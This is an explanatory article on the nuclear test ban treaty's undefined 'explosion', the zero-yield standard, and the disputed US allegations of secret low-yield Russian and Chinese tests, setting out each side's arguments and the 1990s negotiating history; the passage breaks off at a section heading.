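# The zero-yield nuclear test ban and the charges of secret Russian and Chinese tests

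## Nuclear explosions, subcritical experiments and the test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is a 1996 agreement to give up all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or for any other purpose. States carried out more than 2,000 test explosions before it and have tested on only ten occasions since, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the treaty's monitoring network and prepares for its entry into force. After thirty years the treaty is still not in force, and its text does not define "explosion". Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of experiments that release a small amount of nuclear energy, and in 2026 it accused China of secret testing as well. Both governments deny the charges. The alleged tests are much smaller than those of the Cold War, some of them perhaps millions of times smaller, so a good deal of the argument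 is about what counts as a nuclear explosion.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, when a neutron strikes it. The fragments fly apart with a great deal of energy, and two or three neutrons come out with them. Some of these neutrons escape from the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The rest cause further fissions, which release more neutrons in a chain reaction.

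Whether the chain grows or dies depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with N fissions, the nth generation after them contains N × kⁿ fissions. Starting from a thousand fissions, the fiftieth generation contains about five if k is 0.9 and about 117,000 if k is 1.1.

Physicists call a system subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1. A power reactor runs steadily with k equal to 1. When a small reactor in Idaho reached criticality in June 2026, PBS News' *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026) described this state as a self-sustaining chain reaction that can release energy steadily. A bomb needs k well above 1, but only for an instant, since one generation lasts roughly ten billionths of a second. The heat then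 drives the material apart, more neutrons escape, and k falls below 1 again. The energy released depends on how fast the reaction grew and how long it lasted.

Some nuclei still split in a subcritical experiment, so it releases some nuclear energy, though a trifling amount. If each fission causes k more on average, and k is below 1, then N starting fissions lead to N/(1 − k) fissions in total. That is ten for every starting fission when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. Governments use "zero yield" to mean that no self-sustaining reaction took place. An experiment that stays just under k = 1 and one that briefly goes just over it can release very similar amounts of energy, but on the American reading of the treaty the first is lawful and the second is a violation.

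### From grams to megatons

The yield of a test is the nuclear energy it releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. Very little material has to fission to produce a measurable yield. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, equates 2 kilograms of TNT with the fission of 0.12 milligrams of uranium or plutonium. About 1.2 kilograms of plutonium, ten million times as much, fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb and produced a yield of about 20 kilotons.

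Subcritical experiments are at the bottom of the scale. Chemical explosives act on a sample of fissile material, usually plutonium, but k stays below 1 throughout, so no critical mass forms. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American weapons laboratories, use them to study how the material behaves under these conditions. The United States carries them out underground in Nevada, and had held 34 by the time it completed the first experiment in a series named Nimble, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains the American warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* notes that Russia reportedly began holding its own in 1998.

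A hydronuclear experiment also uses explosives and fissile material, but the reaction goes slightly supercritical before it stops. The "hydro" refers to the way metals flow like liquids under the pressure of an explosion. Governments have never used the same definition of the term. According to the National Research Council, the United States historically used it only for yields below the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT, while Russia used it for yields up to 100 kilograms. Another definition sets the limit at the energy of the chemical explosive that drives the experiment.

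During a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, American laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to settle safety questions about weapons already in production. They limited the nuclear yield to about half a kilogram of TNT equivalent, and the largest actual release was under 5 grams. President Eisenhower decided that these experiments did not count as nuclear weapon tests. Russian experts say Soviet scientists carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed everything with a yield below 1 ton as a laboratory experiment and left it out of his catalogue of Soviet tests.

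| Yield in TNT equivalent | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Zero, by convention | Subcritical experiments |
| Under 5 grams | The American hydronuclear experiments of 1958–61 |
| Up to 2 kilograms | "Hydronuclear" in the historical American sense |
| Up to 100 kilograms | "Hydronuclear" in the Russian sense |
| Up to 1 ton | Experiments that Mikhailov did not count as tests |
| Tens to hundreds of tons | The test that the United States alleges China held in 2020 |
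| 380 tons | Sterling, an American test of 1966 in an underground salt cavity |
| About 20 kilotons | The Nagasaki bomb |
| Roughly 1 kiloton to several megatons | Most weapon tests of the Cold War |

The alleged Chinese test's place in the table is inferred from its seismic trace. American officials point to an event of magnitude 2.75. By the National Research Council's conversion, a magnitude of 2.8 corresponds to about 22 tons if the device was in close contact with hard rock. In a large cavity, which muffles the seismic waves, an explosion of 400 to 900 tons could produce the same magnitude. The experiments the United States attributes to Russia are harder to place. *Nuclear Testing*, an April 2026 policy brief by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, describes the charge as one of supercritical experiments of the kind sometimes called hydronuclear, which would suggest the rows measured in kilograms.

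### What Article I says

Article I of the treaty, as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), obliges each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear ...". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The article sets no minimum yield and gives no physical criterion for telling an explosion from an experiment that merely releases some nuclear energy.

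The United States interprets the ban through what it calls the zero-yield standard. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the State Department as saying in 2019 that states must refrain from "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". This puts the legal line at criticality, so subcritical experiments are lawful, but a hydronuclear experiment breaks the ban even if its yield equals only a few grams of TNT. Reactors also sustain chain reactions, but the State Department does not regard them as explosions and lists them among permitted activities, along with computer modelling and subcritical experiments. Whether Russia and China accepted the same line has to be judged from the negotiating record.

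### A treaty with 179 ratifications that is not in force

As of late 2026, 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it. Documents from earlier in the year give 187 and 178 because Tonga had not yet signed or ratified. The United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), a formal notice to governments, records that Tonga signed on 7 July 2026, and the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports that it ratified the treaty the same day.

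Under Article XIV, the test ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all of 44 named states, each with nuclear technology, have ratified it. Most treaties require only a modest number of states to join. Nine of the 44 have no ratification in effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia remains a signatory but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from entering into force, and a new ratification from a state outside the list, such as Tonga's, does not bring that closer.

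Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the ban, applies this rule to every signatory in its December 2025 white paper, *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The paper also cites a September 2016 joint statement in which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the test ban treaty's object and purpose.

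The duty lapses once a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States told a United Nations committee in 2025 that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification", according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. The word "currently" arguably means this is not a renunciation, and the United States has not withdrawn its signature. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, so they have no obligations under the treaty.

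The main day-to-day restraint on the nuclear powers is a set of moratoria, each a government's own declaration that it has stopped testing. A government can end its moratorium without any international procedure, whereas if the treaty were in force, a party could withdraw only by giving six months' notice and stating the extraordinary events that had put its supreme interests at risk. The American moratorium began with a 1992 law, and successive presidents have continued it.

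Each government also decides what its moratorium covers and need not disclose the details. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, a set of recommendations from February 2026, urges the United States, Russia and China to begin expert talks on how each understands its own commitment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a US think tank, quotes an American statement that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its moratorium in a manner consistent with the zero-yield standard. That is a charge of bad faith only if Russia's moratorium promised zero yield in the American sense. If Russia had always meant to allow itself hydronuclear experiments, the same conduct would show that the two governments had promised different things.

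The treaty's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is already operating, although the treaty is not yet in force. More than 90 per cent of its planned 337 facilities are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but it can miss very small explosions or fail to distinguish them from other events. Inspections that might resolve such cases cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

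### The last acknowledged tests, and the charges

The Arms Control Association's tally of nuclear tests, listed with the date of each country's last acknowledged test, shows how long most of the halts in testing have lasted.

| State | Tests | Last acknowledged test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 715 | October 1990 | Signed; ratification withdrawn |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
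| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | Signed |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |

Russia inherited the Soviet record and acknowledges no test of its own. Nuclear explosions may not have ended entirely in 1990, however, because Mikhailov's count excludes explosions with yields under a ton. The National Research Council found it unclear whether hydronuclear experiments had continued after 1990 at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

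The United States accuses both Russia and China of conducting tests that produced nuclear yield. In 2020 the State Department's compliance report, its yearly public assessment of whether states keep their arms control commitments, concluded that Russia had conducted weapons-related experiments that "have created nuclear yield". In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, alleged at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. He said that China had used a large underground chamber to weaken the explosion's seismic signal, a technique known as decoupling. Russia and China both deny testing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reported after a United Nations meeting in August 2026. Daryl Kimball (2026),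 director of the Arms Control Association, said in his October remarks, *The CTBT at 30*, that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against either country.

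## What the accusers, the accused and the treaty's supporters say

Opinions in this dispute do not always follow nationality. Some of the sharpest critics of the American officials are American, and the diplomat who negotiated the treaty for Russia agrees with the State Department that it bans hydronuclear experiments. Some people doubt that the tests took place, while others care more about what the United States should do if they did.

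### Secret intelligence and concealment

DiNanno repeated the State Department's older charge against Russia in his Geneva speech, officially published as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Besides the alleged explosion of June 2020, he accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not say that China had held a test of that size.

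Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, took questions on the charges eleven days later at a Washington think tank. The Hudson Institute published the transcript as *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Yeaw uses "yield-producing" for any test in which k exceeds 1, from a hydronuclear experiment of a few grams to a full weapon test. He pointed to the seismic record and invited seismologists abroad to check it. When a reporter asked how much the conclusion depended on intelligence, he declined to add anything.

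In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Christopher Ford (2026) infers that DiNanno and Yeaw must have sources other than seismic data. Ford held DiNanno's present post during the first Trump administration, when DiNanno reported to him, and had earlier run the State Department's work on arms control compliance. He argues that both officials claimed to know things about China that a seismometer cannot reveal, such as whether a government is preparing tests or what yields its designers have in mind, because it only records a tremor after the fact. He is not surprised that Washington keeps its other sources secret.

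The State Department's 2020 compliance report raised concerns about China's adherence to the zero-yield standard, and officials had drafted it before the alleged test that June. Ford, who helped prepare the report, writes that its few sentences on China were all he and his colleagues were allowed to publish, and that a classified annex contained more. If so, American officials already had grounds for suspicion before the June event.

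Ford finds the charges "highly credible", and unlike most commentators, he has seen at least some of the secret material on this subject. But intelligence about preparations is evidence of what China intended, and a state can prepare a test without holding it. The earlier suspicion supports his argument but also weakens it, because analysts who already expect cheating may be quicker to read an ambiguous tremor as a test.

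DiNanno also said the Chinese military disguised the explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". On this view, a government that thought small tests lawful would not bother to muffle them. Secrecy alone would prove little, since every nuclear power hides its weapons research, lawful or not. Decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, is stronger evidence because a laboratory would not need it just to protect the details of a warhead. But the inference works only if China did use a cavity, which is itself part of the allegation.

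It also applies poorly to Russia. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who favours American testing, points out that Mikhailov, the minister who left the smallest experiments out of his catalogue of Soviet tests, spoke openly about hydronuclear experiments. Schneider (2026) writes in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* that Mikhailov was apparently trying to legitimise them under the test ban. Schneider also cites a declassified American intelligence brief from 1999 on Russian officials who said such experiments would let them continue designing and maintaining warheads within the treaty's limits. Arguing publicly that the experiments were allowed suggests that Russian officials did not think they were forbidden. So even if both countries did what the United States alleges, China may have knowingly broken a rule that Russia had read differently.

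### The argument for matching tests

The accusers conclude from these charges that the United States should permit itself small supercritical experiments, and Ford has argued for this longer than most. They say that Russia and probably China conduct such experiments, and that weapon designers may learn useful things even from an extremely small yield. The United States has forgone that knowledge for decades, and they argue that its rivals will continue to gain on it if it alone keeps holding back.

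Ford writes that he put the idea to his superiors at the State Department six or seven years ago. At a National Defense University roundtable in late 2024, he recommended that Washington amend its policy to allow "small-scale yield-producing tests" like those officials attributed to Russia and perhaps China. "I wish nobody was testing at all," he writes, but he does not want the United States to stand still while its adversaries use tests to improve their weapons.

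Yeaw argues from fairness. He likes to quote Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, who testified around the time of the Senate's 1999 debate on the treaty. Robinson warned that the United States would live at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero while adversaries could test at yields too small for it to detect. Yeaw says that this has now happened. He compares the president's promise to test "on an equal basis" to the president's tariffs, which he also sees as a way to put the United States on equal terms with other countries. In his speech, DiNanno makes a more general argument, borrowed from the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that whether a violator gains depends on the political and military consequences once the violation is detected.

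Yeaw makes the most precise objection to the treaty itself, calling it a potential "fig leaf" if monitors cannot detect ultra-low-yield tests and a state can learn a significant amount from them. Both conditions must hold, because undetectable tests would not harm the United States if the state learned nothing from them, and detectable tests would expose the cheating even if they were valuable.

Yeaw relies largely on the rivals' behaviour for the second condition. He says that nations do not take such risks without expecting a significant gain. This is reasonable if one already accepts that the tests took place, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts it. Governments also misjudge what their programmes are worth. Yeaw said that he could not say much about the advantages, but he cited members of a 2009 congressional commission who thought that low-yield tests might be improving Russian and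 perhaps Chinese capabilities for fighting a nuclear war. Schneider gives more detail. He argues that hydronuclear experiments help designers check that weapons are safe and reliable, and that tests of hundreds of tons would be far more valuable because they could show whether the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon works.

It is not clear how large a US test on an "equal basis" would be. Yeaw has ruled out a return to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere and says that Russia and China set the standard. But the United States has accused the two countries of activities that differ widely in scale. If Russia's experiments are hydronuclear, their yields are below one ton, apparently Russia's threshold for a nuclear test. The tests that China allegedly prepared would be at least hundreds of times larger, according to Schneider. When an interviewer asked what "equal basis" meant, Yeaw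 mentioned the preparations for tests of hundreds of tons, said "That's a basis," and left the choice to the president. Ford's proposal for small tests like those of Russia and China covers the same range.

Ford would continue the tests "until our adversaries convince us that they've stopped". But if American instruments cannot detect the rivals' experiments, they cannot show that the experiments have stopped, and a Russian or Chinese announcement would be unlikely to persuade officials who disbelieve the present denials. Ford's condition therefore cannot be met without a trustworthy way of checking for very small tests. Yeaw seems to accept part of this, since he told his audience that future talks with Russia and China might well cover nuclear testing and "some means of verification".

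The administration has not settled on a plan. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) took Yeaw's February remarks to mean that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. According to Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, DiNanno told a Senate committee in March that officials were still deciding how to carry out the president's order and that any tests would be underground. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, had said the previous autumn that the testing would involve no nuclear explosions.

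### Moscow's replies since 2019

Russian officials have rejected the charge since American intelligence made it public in May 2019. The Foreign Ministry called it a "crude provocation" that might be meant to divert attention from the American refusal to ratify the treaty, the Associated Press reported at the time. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov dismissed it as nonsense, according to the state news agency TASS. Reuters' *Russia Calls U.S. Nuclear Accusation an Attack on Global Arms Control* (2019) reports that Anatoly Antonov, then ambassador in Washington, described it on Russian television as a planned attack on arms control as a whole.

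Russia's denials became more carefully worded in 2020, after the State Department put the charge in its compliance report. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told TASS in April that Russia had not deviated from its moratorium or from its obligations under the treaty. In July the Foreign Ministry complained, in a statement carried by TASS, that the Americans had offered no evidence and had admitted they did not know whether Russia had conducted any such experiments in 2019. The ministry added that Russia "should not follow any 'US standards'" on nuclear testing.

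These statements deny that Russia breached its commitments, but they do not say that every Russian experiment stayed subcritical. A government that considered hydronuclear experiments lawful could have made the same statements honestly. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was blunter in February 2026, telling reporters that neither Russia nor China "has conducted any nuclear tests" (Reuters, published by Internazionale as *Kremlin says neither China nor Russia have carried out secret nuclear tests*, 2026). Even this denial depends on the definition of a test, and Mikhailov did not use the word for anything under a ton. None of this shows that Russia did conduct hydronuclear experiments. Officials often answer an accusation in the terms of the rule at issue, so an innocent government might have chosen the same words.

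Grigory Berdennikov, who led the Russian delegation in the treaty negotiations, gave a fuller defence in June 2020, after leaving the government. He told Chernenko (2020), in *US allegations are not backed up by any evidence*, that hydronuclear explosions involve a chain reaction and that the treaty prohibits them. But he argued that nobody can tell whether a very small blast involved a chain reaction unless inspectors take samples at the site, so the American accusations "are not supported and cannot be supported by any evidence". Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, was still making this argument in November 2026, when he said that Washington has no proof against Russia or China and can have none, as Kashevarova reported in *Ульянов* (2026).

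Berdennikov said that letting inspectors in was "out of the question" before the treaty enters into force. He argued that the information they could gather is too sensitive, and that the United States would have no reason to ratify if it could get practically everything the treaty offers without accepting any of its obligations. The Foreign Ministry also insisted that governments should settle disagreements about compliance within the treaty once it is in force. It saw no use in discussing the matter with American officials until the United States ratified.

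Berdennikov may be right about instruments, but an intercepted conversation between two physicists, or a copy of their results, could also show that an experiment in a tunnel went supercritical. Outsiders could not check such evidence, so they have good reason to withhold judgement, but the American government may still have it. The argument about ratification has also weakened. In 2020 Russia could invite the United States to join a treaty that Russia had ratified twenty years before. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and now neither country has one in effect.

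Moscow's counter-charge concerns the American test site in Nevada. Berdennikov suspected that a new underground facility there could hold hydronuclear experiments as well as permitted ones, and he had heard nothing to suggest the Americans would admit visitors. In 2020 Ryabkov claimed that the United States might be bringing the site to high alert, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. *Russia accuses US of plans to conduct nuclear tests* (Ren, 2023) reported that he went further in October 2023 and accused Washington of preparing for nuclear tests there. The State Department rejected this as an attempt to raise tensions during the war in Ukraine, according to The African Mirror.

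Russian officials have been more restrained about what the Americans have actually done at the site. Later that October the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Lavrov said that Russia was checking the facts and had no reports of a violation, according to TASS. After an American subcritical experiment in May 2024, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova told TASS that, based on the information the Americans had released, it fit Russia's own understanding of "subcritical". In these statements Russian officials accuse the United States of preparing to test, a lesser charge than the one against Russia, which is accused of having tested in secret.

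Still, the Nevada argument has some merit. Foreigners cannot confirm that American experiments stay below k = 1, and Americans cannot confirm that Russian ones do. A country's ability to run a forbidden experiment also does not prove that it has run one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019) objected to the original American charge on this ground, because the intelligence chief who made the charge would say only, when questioned, that Russia had the "capability" to conduct such tests.

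Moscow also has a matching policy. Zakharova said in September 2026 that Russia still observes the moratorium that the Soviet Union declared in 1990, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия соблюдает мораторий на ядерные испытания, заявил МИД* (2026). Russia says it will not test first, but it promises what Antonov called a "mirror response" if the United States tests. Each government's conduct therefore depends on what it believes about the other's. If Russia has conducted no experiments that it regards as tests, an American test that Ford would consider a reply would look to Moscow like the first move and would call for the mirror response it has promised.

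### Beijing's replies

In autumn 2025, when President Trump first hinted that China was running a secret test programme, China denied it. After DiNanno's speech, it responded to the allegations almost daily. AFP's *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry statement of 9 February that called the allegations "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing excuses to restart its own tests. The next day, the ministry described the American remarks as a manoeuvre to gain nuclear hegemony and escape the duty to disarm, according to state broadcaster CGTN's *China* (2026).

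In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026), Li, China's ambassador in Vienna, points out that the CTBTO's network detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time in question. He concludes that the accusation is "completely groundless". That doesn't follow from his evidence, which counts against a large explosion that nobody has alleged. The network cannot reliably identify small explosions, so it would probably have detected no such event even if China had held a small, muffled test.

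At the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, another Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China had "never" engaged in activities that violate the treaty and that the charge was "merely a pretext" for American testing. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw complained at the same session that China had refused to accept seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. The accusers count this refusal against Beijing, since an innocent state could use nearby stations to clear itself. But China has generally been unwilling to disclose much about its nuclear forces, so it might equally have refused out of habit.

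The American motive is little evidence of what happened in 2020, because a charge can be true and also serve as a pretext. But Beijing has reason to link the charge to American testing plans, since the officials who make it openly call it a reason to test. DiNanno made the charge more than five years after the alleged test, in a passage explaining the president's order to resume testing. In August 2026, Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations for explosive tests (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

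### Measurement and ratification instead of tests

The treaty's supporters agree with the accusers about what it prohibits. Kimball holds that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, understand the test ban to rule out any self-sustaining chain reaction. As evidence that China accepted this, Kimball quotes its chief negotiator, who said in March 1996 that the ban would apply "without any threshold". Lynn Rusten, who wrote the Deep Cuts Commission's brief on the moratorium, also says that the negotiators agreed on a zero-yield ban. If they are right, a supercritical experiment of a few grams is a violation whoever conducts it, and Russia cannot excuse one by saying that it understood the ban differently.

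The doubters suspend judgement on the facts. Kimball calls the seismic data on the alleged Chinese test inconclusive but does not say the charge is false. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from PISM, a Polish institute of international affairs, reports that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by mid-February 2026. This lack of confirmation gives the doubters less support than it may seem to, because few states could check a claim that rests on secret American information.

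The treaty's supporters mainly argue that the United States should not test even if the charge is proved. "Two nuclear wrongs don't make a right," Kimball says. An American test would give other governments a reason, or at least an excuse, to test as well, and those with the least experience would learn the most. China has tested far less often than the United States or Russia, so Rusten thinks it arguably has much more to gain than either from a general return to testing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* says China was the last of the three to stop because its designers needed more tests to perfect a warhead small enough for a road-mobile missile. On this account, the moratorium preserves an American lead that the United States would lose by testing in response.

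Rusten also fears that renewed testing would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise to negotiate a test ban was central to winning members' agreement in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. If the nuclear powers resumed testing, states without nuclear weapons would have reason to feel cheated, and North Korea and others might be tempted to test too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a resumption "a step toward nuclear anarchy".

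The supporters also do not think that the United States needs the information. Rusten notes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the stockpile requires no explosive tests. Kimball says the heads of the NNSA and of US Strategic Command have repeated this since the president's order. Some American weapon scientists disagree, for a different reason from Ford's. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that they think the United States must eventually test to be sure of its own weapons, no matter what other countries do.

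Kimball and Rusten want the nuclear powers to measure what happens at one another's test sites instead of testing, and to bring the treaty into force so that inspectors can investigate suspicious events. They prefer quiet technical talks to public accusations. In May 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in a statement, quoted by Kimball, that proposed talks on ways to detect "tests of any yield" and so ensure that nuclear powers keep to a zero-yield standard. The accusers and their critics can both support that proposal, though they disagree about whether the United States should test in the meantime.

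The supporters' case also has weaknesses. Kimball says that all five powers understand the ban alike, but Rusten recommends that the United States, Russia and China hold talks on how each interprets its moratorium, which suggests that she is less sure. Russia's refusal to follow "US standards" seems to justify her caution. Kimball also argues that tiny tests are worth little, citing a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences that he reads as finding no or very limited value in tests below 10 tons for designing new warheads. This argument is weaker for China than for Russia, because DiNanno claims that China was preparing for tests at least ten times that size.

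The proposed remedy also depends on cooperation from the governments under suspicion. China has reportedly turned down seismic stations. Russian officials have refused access before the treaty enters into force, and the United States is not seeking ratification. Kimball and Rusten therefore face the same problem as Ford, who needs some way to learn that the rivals have stopped testing. They can reply that waiting for cooperation does less damage than testing without it, but that is true only if the rivals gain little in the meantime.

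### The position of the CTBTO

The CTBTO publishes what its stations record and has neither endorsed nor rejected the American charges. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, first said in February 2026 that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged Chinese explosion. On 17 February, after Yeaw gave details, Floyd added that the network had picked up two very small seismic events, too weak for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from those data alone.

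People on every side have drawn conclusions from these statements that Floyd's wording does not support. Li Song treats the first statement as proof of innocence. Yeaw complains that the organisation used to claim it could detect any test anywhere and "came late to the party" in admitting its limits. Schneider suggests that the two events might have been nuclear detonations.

He opposes nuclear testing in general, and his job includes promoting the treaty. In April 2026 he warned that a test by any nation would lead others to follow, in a spiral that might never stop, Newsday (2026) reported. That November he said in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that it alarms him when states consider a return to testing. His opposition to testing does not commit him to a view on whether Russia or China has cheated.

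### The cruxes

Five questions separate these positions, and a person could side with the accusers on some and with their critics on others.

1. What does the treaty ban? If Russia never agreed that a supercritical experiment of a few kilograms is an explosion, the United States could be right about the physics and still have caught no one breaking a promise. The charge against China depends less on this, because a blast of tens of tons exceeds every definition of a permitted experiment that any of the governments has used.
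2. How small an explosion can outsiders detect and identify? Robinson's "intolerable disadvantage" exists only below that limit, and the limit differs between a remote desert and a closely monitored test site.
3. What happened at Novaya Zemlya and at Lop Nur? The evidence is different in each case, and either charge could be true without the other.
4. What can weapon designers learn from small tests? The answer may be very little at a few kilograms and a good deal at several hundred tons. It also depends on how many tests a country has already held.
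5. What does unproven cheating do to the ban? Ford thinks that a state which keeps to zero while others may not is simply falling behind. Kimball and Rusten think that even a ban with doubtful compliance at the bottom of the scale is worth keeping, because it still prevents the larger tests from which China and newer nuclear powers would learn the most.

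## Whether the treaty bans every nuclear yield

The wording of Article I is older than the zero-yield standard. Its ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests lawful. Australia proposed the phrase for the new treaty in March 1995, when all five nuclear powers still wanted to keep some kind of nuclear explosion lawful. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report on the talks by a British disarmament group, says the Australian text was at first thought broad enough to allow low-yield tests. Over the next fourteen months the five powers gave up these tests, but the wording did not change. The text alone therefore cannot show whether a nuclear release equivalent to a few grams of TNT is a violation,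 which depends largely on what governments said they were agreeing to.

### What each power wanted to keep

The negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The nuclear powers discussed small tests privately among themselves, under the heading "activities not prohibited". Most of what outsiders know about the figures discussed comes from Rebecca Johnson, a test-ban campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva and later interviewed several of the ambassadors. Some of the numbers in *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) are therefore reported bargaining positions that no government has published.

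The United States wanted to allow experiments of up to 4 pounds of TNT equivalent, or 1.8 kilograms. In 1993 the Clinton administration had argued internally over a treaty that would permit tests of up to a kiloton. It decided on a comprehensive ban instead, but counted any yield up to 4 pounds as zero. The figure came from a safety rule under which American designers call a warhead "one-point safe" if a bullet strike or a fall has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 pounds. The administration called the allowance a margin for error and denied that it was a threshold.

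Britain reportedly wanted about 45 kilograms and Russia 10 tons. Both said they needed small tests to keep their weapons safe and reliable, and neither had instruments as good as the American ones, so they needed larger explosions to learn anything useful. France, which had not yet perfected the computer simulations it hoped would replace testing, wanted 100 to 300 tons. Britain and France also proposed a clause allowing safety tests "in exceptional circumstances", perhaps one every five or ten years. They argued that, unlike the United States and Russia, they had too few types of weapon to retire a doubtful one.

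China publicly took the strictest position of the five. It proposed to ban any nuclear weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy". Chinese officials feared that the United States, unlike China, could learn a good deal from a test with a yield of a few kilograms. The Acronym Institute judged that China's main purpose was to block a low threshold that would help only the United States. If there had to be a threshold, China reportedly preferred one of around 500 tons. It also wanted to keep the right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for mining or construction, so its proposed ban covered only weapon tests.

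### Why "explosion" has no definition

In its first major statement, China called for a precise text with "no loopholes or ambiguities". Johnson writes that the other four powers at first avoided a definition to preserve some ambiguity, which would let them continue low-yield tests.

The American government later gave a more practical reason. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997 with an article-by-article analysis, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 105-28* (1997) records. The section on basic obligations, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts as *Article I*, explains that American officials thought a definition unnecessary and probably "problematic". They pointed out that the treaty bans nuclear explosions, and that many other activities release nuclear energy. A ban on every release would have covered power reactors, laser fusion and subcritical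 experiments.

India ran into this difficulty in June 1995, when it proposed the only serious definition put forward during the negotiations. Its text, adapted from one by an American environmental group, would have banned states from releasing nuclear energy by using explosives or any other means to compress or bring together fissile or fusion material. That clearly covered hydronuclear experiments, in which explosives drive fissile material slightly past criticality. But it also seemed to cover laser fusion, which India itself wanted to develop. The nuclear powers objected that it would forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war. India offered to revise the text and later inserted the word "rapid", but Western delegations never took up the offer. They preferred the Australian wording, with a shared understanding that it meant zero yield.

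### The move to zero

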